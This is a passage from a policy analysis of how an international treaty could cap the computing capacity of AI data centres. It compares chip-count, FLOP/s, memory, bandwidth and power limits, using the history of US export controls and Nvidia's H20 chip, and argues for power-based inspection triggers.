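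These gains multiply the gains from hardware. After five years at Tadepalli's central rate, a facility capped at 100,000 accelerators could do what would have taken about 1,000 times as much computation at the start. Under a FLOP/s cap, the multiple would be 100.

Past rates of algorithmic progress may not be a good guide to progress under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, finds that the gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. At 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 can finish in about ten seconds, a decade of new methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain. At the scale of the leading models in 2023, the gain was thousands-fold. If this pattern holds, a cap that keeps training runs small will also age more slowly, although nobody has measured the effect at the sizes the treaty proposals would allow.

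Gundlach and colleagues also find that the move to the transformer architecture produced 72% of the gain at the 2023 scale, measured in logarithms. A cap might therefore work for years and then lose most of its effect when someone publishes a better architecture.

The pace also depends on how many people work on it. Tadepalli calculates that efficiency has roughly doubled with each doubling of research effort, and staff numbers at the leading laboratories have more than doubled every year since 2022. If a cap led companies to hire fewer researchers, progress would probably slow. But AI systems are starting to do some of this research themselves. Tadepalli mainly examines whether that could make progress accelerate without growth in hardware or human staff, which he calls a software intelligence explosion. This happens in 49% of his simulations. He warns that the figure is not a probability,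 and his model leaves out researchers' need for computation to run experiments, which could slow progress. If such an explosion did happen, a fixed FLOP/s cap would weaken faster every year.

### MTOPS and its successors

US export controls provide a long record of what happens to a fixed computing threshold as chips improve. In the early 1990s, the rules measured computers by composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula combined different kinds of operation and adjusted for number length and for how closely a machine's processors worked together. In 1991, the rules defined a supercomputer as any machine with at least 195 MTOPS. In 1994, the government raised the threshold to 1,500.

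From 1996, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in those countries, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers. The government then raised the civilian threshold five times.

| Announced | Tier 3 threshold for civilian buyers |
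|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000, now also for military buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a 27-fold increase in a little over six years, or a factor of about 1.7 per year. The government was roughly keeping up with the market. By 1999, Apple's Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer, was fast enough to fall under some of the controls, and Apple ran a television advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks.

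Congress tried to slow the increases. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The president could raise that level only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days, a period Congress later cut to 60.

In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the study behind the 1996 thresholds lacked the evidence to support its claim that controls on faster machines had become unworkable. In 2000 it called MTOPS an outdated measure and concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster, which is the splitting problem again. In 2002 it found that the justification for the 190,000 MTOPS threshold had not properly assessed how other countries' militaries might use such machines.

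In April 2006, the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance:

APP = sum over processors of (64-bit operations per second × weight)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second. The first threshold was 0.75 WT, and by 2015 the threshold had reached 12.5 WT.

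APP was simpler than the formula it replaced, but it also became outdated. It counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, which suited weather models and weapons simulations, so it misses nearly everything that makes an H100 useful for AI. To control AI chips in 2022, the government had to introduce a different measure. Whoever can update a cap therefore needs the power to change the metric as well as the number.

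### Should the cap rise or fall?

The MTOPS thresholds only went up, which made some sense for an export control. Refusing to sell an American machine achieved little once buyers abroad could get an equally fast one from another supplier. A size cap that covers every country leaves no outside supplier, so this argument for loosening the limit mostly doesn't apply.

One reason to raise a cap over time is that a low cap eventually catches ordinary equipment, as happened with the Power Mac. Two Rubins now exceed the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues allow outside monitored facilities. If chips keep improving, small firms and university departments will exceed that limit in their normal work, and monitoring all of them will take far more inspectors. This reason is much weaker for a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which still takes 157 full racks of Rubins to reach.

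A fixed FLOP/s cap also gets harder to check, because a facility at the limit needs less power and cooling as chips become more efficient. The reference facility needs at least 150 MW in total today. At the efficiency gains above, a facility with the same speed would need less than 10 MW in roughly eight to ten years, and satellite detection becomes unreliable at about that level. Raising the cap would keep the largest lawful sites visible, but it would not help reveal an illegal site just above the old limit. The better response is to rely more on chip records over time.

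Some people would also raise the cap once researchers know how to make more capable systems safe. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is meant to last only until then. This position is reasonable, but it doesn't support a cap that loosens automatically, because hardware trends can't show when that point has come.

The case for lowering the cap rests on improving algorithms. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at their FLOP limit will be more capable by the time a treaty takes effect, "potentially much more". On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the leading models improved by about 0.55 points a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held constant, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. On the central figures, a perfectly enforced limit on training compute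 would have removed less than half of recent progress. If the drafters are concerned about a particular level of capability, the limit has to fall.

### Ways to update it

A fixed schedule writes future values into the rule. This works fairly well for hardware. Suppose a chip cap falls by a factor of 1.6 each year, from 100,000 to about 9,500 after five years. If chips actually improve by a factor of 1.5 or 1.7 a year, the cap will end up permitting 28% too little computing capacity or 35% too much, an error drafters could accept. A fixed schedule fails for algorithmic progress. A FLOP/s cap that fell by a factor of 2.5 each year would end up about 12 times too strict if the true rate were at the low end of Tadepalli's range, and 245 times too lax if it were at the high end.

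A falling chip cap is also unfair to owners of old equipment. An operator with 100,000 H100s would have to remove 37,500 of them after the first year, even though its computing speed had not changed.

Indexing adjusts the cap using measured chip performance instead of a forecast. The cap might be 100,000 divided by the speed of the best chip on sale, in H100-equivalents. When Rubin arrived, it would have fallen immediately to 11,300 chips, and the same owner of old H100s would have lost nearly nine-tenths of its facility. Somebody would also have to decide whether a chip that a company makes only for itself counts as the best one. Indexing a chip count is a roundabout way to reach a FLOP/s cap, which counts each chip at its own speed. Indexing makes more sense for a power cap, if drafters chose power because outsiders can check it. At the efficiency of the Abilene site, the 145 MW cap would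 fall to 81 MW, but operators with older chips would need time to replace them.

Periodic review leaves the decision to people who can look at the evidence, but its timing can be uneven. In the MTOPS record, more than three years passed between the first two announcements in the table, and four more followed in the next two and a half years. The rule for when reviewers can't agree matters most. Under a cap on chips or megawatts, the old number stays in force and permits more computing each year, so a stalemate favours whoever wants a looser cap. Drafters can reverse this by having the cap decrease on a set date unless the parties vote to keep it unchanged.

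Delegating to a technical body is the quickest way to change the cap. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, the parties could change the thresholds after it took effect. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions, and an executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that fewer parties have to agree to each change. Other countries would be letting two rivals decide how large their data centres may be, and many would want limits on that power. The treaty could, for example, let the technical body lower the cap by up to half in any year and require a vote of all parties for a larger cut or any increase.

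With a cap in FLOP/s or TPP, the body would not need to track each new chip. Its main job would be to estimate how much capability a fixed amount of computation produces, and current estimates are poor. Companies hold most of the data that would improve them, so the body would need the right to see how much computation went into new models and how well those models perform.

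## Using more than one metric in a single cap

Outsiders can estimate a facility's megawatts but can't reliably convert them into computing speed. TPP tracks speed well, but outsiders can't determine it from satellite images. A cap that uses both might combine their strengths or their weaknesses, depending on how the drafters join them.

### Either-or, both-and, and triggers

Take a rule with two numbers, 100,000 H100-equivalents and 145 MW of IT power, which are the reference facility's own values.

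- An either-or rule forbids any facility that exceeds at least one of the numbers.
- A both-and rule forbids only a facility that exceeds both.
- In a trigger rule, one number is the legal limit and exceeding the other leads to an inspection. If computing is the legal limit, a facility above 145 MW has broken no rule, but inspectors may enter and add up its TPP.

A cap written as a permission needs "and" where the same cap written as a prohibition needs "or", and vice versa. For example, "A facility is lawful if it is under 100,000 H100-equivalents and under 145 MW" is an either-or rule, because exceeding either number breaks it.

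The table applies the three rules to five facilities, assuming the drafter wants to limit computing to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The middle rows replace the reference facility's H100s with newer chips that use the same power.

| Facility | H100-equivalents | IT power | Either-or | Both-and | Trigger at 145 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 145 MW | lawful | lawful | no inspection |
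| 120,000 H100s | 120,000 | 174 MW | violation | violation | inspection finds violation |
| Blackwells, same power | 186,000 | 145 MW | violation | lawful, a miss | no inspection, a miss |
| Rubins, same power | 358,000 | 145 MW | violation | lawful, a miss | no inspection, a miss |
| 80,000 H100s and 40 MW of ordinary servers | 80,000 | 156 MW | violation, a false alarm | lawful | inspection clears it |

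A rule that a facility breaks only by exceeding both limits does worst. An operator could hold 358,000 H100-equivalents as long as the facility's metered power draw stayed at 145 MW, and could hold more with each new generation of chips.

The either-or rule covers both upgrades, but only because of the computing limit. An operator with Rubins reaches 100,000 H100-equivalents at about 41 MW, so the power limit never affects it. In this table, the power limit changes the result only in the last row, where it produces a false alarm. A second limit is worth having in an either-or rule only if it usefully restricts something the first limit allows.

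The trigger rule works well for the mixed facility, since a visit shows that it complies. It misses the upgrades because 145 MW is the power of a facility full of H100s, and newer chips exceed the legal limit with far less power.

### Computing capacity or memory

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a useful either-or rule. A group of chips is a covered cluster if its computing capacity or its accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which means a total TPP above 253,184 or more than 1,280 GB of memory. A separate test for networked chips determines which chips are added together. The number of chips an operator can keep outside monitored facilities is the smaller of the numbers allowed by the two limits.

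| Chip | TPP | Memory | Allowed by the computing limit | Allowed by the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 |
| H20, a Chinese-market version of the H100 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 106 | 13 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 288 GB | 1 | 4 |

Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to prevent illicit distributed training, in which an operator keeps each of several groups of chips under the threshold and trains one model across them. When the links between groups are slow, this training works best if each group holds a full copy of the model and they exchange updates only occasionally. A group with more memory can hold a larger model. Without the memory limit, a group of 106 H20s would stay under the threshold with 10 TB of memory, eight times what 16 H100s have.

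The memory limit also produces false alarms. Apple has sold desktop computers with 512 GB of memory shared by the main and graphics processors. If that counts as accelerator memory, three of these computers in one office would exceed the 1,280 GB limit while falling far below the computing limit. The treaty would need to define accelerator memory as carefully as it defines TPP.

A more political difficulty is that two limits can constrain the two states that would run the treaty unequally. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory at nearly three times Huawei's in 2026 and nine times in 2028. If Rubin is typical of Nvidia's 2026 chips, Huawei's would have roughly 160 TPP per gigabyte, compared with 198 for the H100. Unmonitored Huawei clusters would then reach the memory limit at about 13 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia clusters could go up to 16. Chinese negotiators would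 notice that difference, but it is small enough to negotiate over.

### TPP and performance density

The October 2023 US export rule uses both "and" and "or" to combine thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre of die. Under the rule, BIS sorts data-centre chips into two controlled categories. An H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

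| Category | A chip belongs to it with |
|---|---|
| Strictest controls (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| Lighter controls (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that are equally powerful together. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 escapes the strictest category only if its density is below 5.92, which requires a die of more than 811 square millimetres. That is close to the maximum die size, so the manufacturer has to put a slow processor on a very large, expensive die. The workaround is still possible with much smaller chips, because a die of about 80 square millimetres with the H100's density has a TPP just under 1,600 and falls outside both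 categories. Ten of those would match an H100, though a buyer would have ten times as many packages to connect.

A facility cap doesn't need a density test. The test is meant to stop buyers from getting around per-chip limits by spreading the same computing power across more, smaller chips. A cap on a facility's total TPP already counts those chips, unless it excludes chips below a high threshold.

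The same rule contains something close to a trigger, because exporters could send chips in the lighter category to China without a full licence but had to notify the government first, so that officials could assess the risk of each product. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls this band a "grey zone" for chips that don't exceed the density threshold but "contravene the original intention of the rule". The band only helps if the next workaround falls inside it, and Nvidia's next chip for China fell outside it.

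### The H20

Nvidia had already slowed the links of the A800 and H800 to fit the first US rule. To fit the second, it designed the H20 with less computing speed but kept the memory. According to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs*, the H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 296 trillion at 8 bits, and has 96 GB of memory that it reads at 4.0 TB/s. The H100 computes almost seven times as fast but has only 80 GB of memory, which it reads at 3.35 TB/s.

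The H20's TPP is 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 line. If its die is the same size as the H100's, its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 line. It therefore fell into neither category and didn't need a notification. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, reported that the H20 ran language models more than 20% faster than the H100, a chip the rule banned.

Memory usually limits how fast a chip can run a model, and the H20 reads its memory about 19% faster than an H100 does. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* says the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second at peak than an H100, with a 25% shorter wait between tokens when it serves few users at once. The computing limit partly worked, because the H20 was a poor chip for training very large models, but Chinese companies could still legally buy it for running models. *The H20 Problem*, from the US think tank Institute for Progress, argued that running models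 had also become central to training them, and asked the government to block the shipments and extend the controls to inference chips.

The government responded in stages. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that added or revised sixteen control entries, including for high-bandwidth memory, but the H20 stayed on sale. On 9 April 2025, about 17 months after the density test took effect, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. In its filing, Nvidia (2025) said the requirement extended to "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Fortune (2025) reported that AMD's MI308 also needed a licence. Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion and reported one of $4.5 billion in its May results. In July the government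 signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce.

The April wording filled the gap crudely. It used one product's specifications as the threshold, and chip designers could not calculate from "combination thereof" whether a slightly slower chip would pass.

A facility cap in TPP alone has the same gap on a larger scale. The reference facility's 1.58 billion TPP would permit about 668,000 H20s. If each runs models 20% faster than an H100, the site could serve as many users as 800,000 H100s. Adding a limit on total memory bandwidth, so that a facility breaks the cap by exceeding either limit, would prevent this. The reference facility's H100s have a total bandwidth of 335,000 TB/s, and a limit at that level would permit about 84,000 H20s. A limit in megawatts would also help, since Nvidia rates the H20 at 400 W and 668,000 of them would draw 267 MW before cooling and networking.

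### The thresholds of January 2026

The US licensing policy of January 2026 limits memory bandwidth directly. BIS had presumed that it would refuse advanced chips to buyers in China and Macau. It now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. A chip that reaches either limit still faces the presumption of denial. The H20, which Nvidia designed with reduced computing speed but very fast memory, is far below both limits. That approach no longer avoids the presumption of denial if the chip's memory bandwidth is 6,500 GB/s or more.

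The limits are generous, though, and BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. The H200 uses the same GH100 processor die as the H100, and IFP attributes its better performance in running models to a sixth memory stack and a newer type of stack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. So the policy closed the gap in memory limits but raised the limit on computing power well above the H20's level.

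Both thresholds apply to single chips, so they don't limit how much computing a buyer can accumulate. To address this, BIS added a third condition that caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. A facility cap would apply its limits to totals from the start.

The bandwidth threshold also shows that a second metric brings its own loopholes. The threshold covers DRAM, the kind of memory stacked beside an H100's processor. Groq's chips keep their data in a different kind of memory, on the processor itself, so on a literal reading almost none of their very high bandwidth would count. A facility cap should count the bandwidth of whatever memory holds the model.

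### A TPP limit with a power trigger

Power is most promising as a trigger for inspections, with the legal limit set in FLOP/s or TPP.

The argument assumes that drafters want to limit computing capacity. For training, that assumption is about as sound as any in this subject, but Nvidia's H20 chip shows that it is weaker for running models. Drafters who care about both uses can add a legal limit on memory bandwidth without changing the rest of the argument.

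Outsiders can observe a facility's power draw, and a facility can't exceed the computing limit without drawing a certain minimum of power. Satellites can find sites well below the size of one at the limit, so the minimum power draw matters more here than visibility. Visibility only helps if every facility over the computing limit is also over the power trigger, which depends on how efficient the best available chips are.

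Inspectors can settle doubtful cases by entering the facility, adding up the chips' TPP and comparing the total with the limit. The treaty would require declared facilities to be accessible, for instance within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. But its executive council must approve special visits, called challenge inspections, and the council's "proactive" decisions need consensus. If approving a visit counts as proactive, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. A power trigger avoids this if the treaty requires an inspection, without a vote, whenever a power reading exceeds the threshold.

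If all three premises hold, an operator that exceeds the limit has to draw enough power to be noticed and then let inspectors count its chips.

### How low the trigger has to be

The trigger has to allow for the best hardware on the market and for errors in the power estimate:

trigger = legal limit ÷ (highest H100-equivalents per MW × error factor)

Epoch AI's outside estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a trigger set at the limit divided by 1.4 would catch a facility exactly at the limit about nine times out of ten. The table uses a legal limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

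| Hardware in the facility | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power | IT power at the legal limit | Trigger for an outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 690 | 145 MW | 104 MW |
| As efficient as Stargate Abilene | 1,237 | 81 MW | 58 MW |
| Rubins | 2,470 | 40 MW | 29 MW |
| Rubins run below full power | 2,860 | 35 MW | 25 MW |

The last row is based on Meta's plan for its Blackwell site, which fitted 16% more chips into the same power by running each one more slowly. The legal limit counts chips at their rated speed, so the extra chips raise the total even though every chip runs slower.

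The trigger should therefore be about 25 MW, less than a fifth of the trigger based on the H100 figure. With sealed meters instead of outside estimates, it could be about 35 MW. If drafters rate Rubin at its higher speed, which is for running models, the trigger for outside estimates would need to be about 17 MW. All these numbers will fall as chips improve.

A low trigger would send inspectors to lawful sites. A 25 MW facility full of H100s has about 17,000 of them, a sixth of the limit. The 96 AI data centres on Epoch AI's list average 157 MW of IT power, so inspectors would have to visit most of them, along with some ordinary cloud sites and cryptocurrency mines. Pilz and Heim's upper figure of 1,325 data centres above 10 MW is a rough guide to the maximum number of sites, though it dates from 2023. For comparison, Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors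 more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Most later visits could be short if inspectors left seals and cameras in place on the first visit.

Inspectors can also prove a violation from power alone, but only if they know that the site is full of accelerators at least as efficient as the H100. Such a site exceeds the limit if its power is above 145 MW. An outside estimate of its power has to be above about 200 MW to prove a violation, and an estimate between 25 and 200 MW can't show whether the site complies.

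### Objections to the power trigger

The conversion factor is the weak point, since governments would argue over it. Manufacturers rate the same chip in different ways, and a state with many sites between 25 and 60 MW would want the less efficient figure. But the factor only determines which sites are inspected, not who has broken the rule, so an error would lead to some unnecessary inspections or some missed sites. Drafters can also limit disputes by requiring every manufacturer to report a chip's peak power along with its TPP, as BIS already requires of exporters under the January 2026 policy. Baker and colleagues list predicting the power use of a particular workload as an unsolved problem, but a trigger only requires knowing the most computing that a megawatt can supply.

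The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, a 1974 arms control agreement, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Outsiders estimated the yield from the strength of the seismic signal, but the conversion depended on the rock under the test site. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, while many seismologists thought the American conversion was wrong. The two countries measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, and the treaty entered into force in 1990 with a protocol for on-site measurement. The example supports combining a legal limit with a different observable quantity, and suggests agreeing on inspections before signing.

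A state could refuse to admit inspectors, but that is true of any limit on computing, and a trigger reduces the number of buildings they need to enter. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can treat refusal as a procedural violation and presume that it indicates a substantive one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The US remote-access rule applies a milder form of this approach to data centres that withhold customer information. Such a presumption seems fair only if the trigger is public and the operator can avoid it. A government could avoid it by keeping a classified computing site under 25 MW, where even Rubin chips run below full power would provide only about 72,000 H100-equivalents.

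A third objection is that more parameters give designers more thresholds to work around. The H20 came within about 1% of one threshold and 10% of another, and Groq's memory would escape a bandwidth limit written for DRAM. An added limit helps the designer under a both-and rule, which a facility breaks only by exceeding every limit. Under an either-or rule, exceeding any one limit is enough, so a badly drafted addition may be useless but can't make the rule looser. The H20 got through because the rule had no limit on memory. Extra limits bring more false alarms and paperwork, which is a good reason to stop at two legal limits. The power trigger isn't a third, and an operator who keeps a lawful facility under it only avoids one visit.

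The strongest objection is that a rule based on megawatts alone would be easier to agree on. Diplomats understand megawatts, utilities already meter them, and each side could check much of the other's compliance without entering a building. But such a rule favours whoever has the newest chips. A legal limit of 35 MW would permit 100,000 H100-equivalents in Rubin chips run below full power, but only about 24,000 H100s. A state whose chips are a generation or two behind would quickly notice this, so the rule may be hard to agree on even though it is easy to explain.

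Megawatts make more sense as a first stage. Governments could require every site above 25 MW to register while they negotiate the computing limit and the inspectors' powers. Scher and colleagues consider a similar sequence in which states declare the chips in data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and in those above 10,000 in the next 30. They compare it to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. They also warn that a staged approach gives states more time to hide chips, and a power register would have the same drawback.
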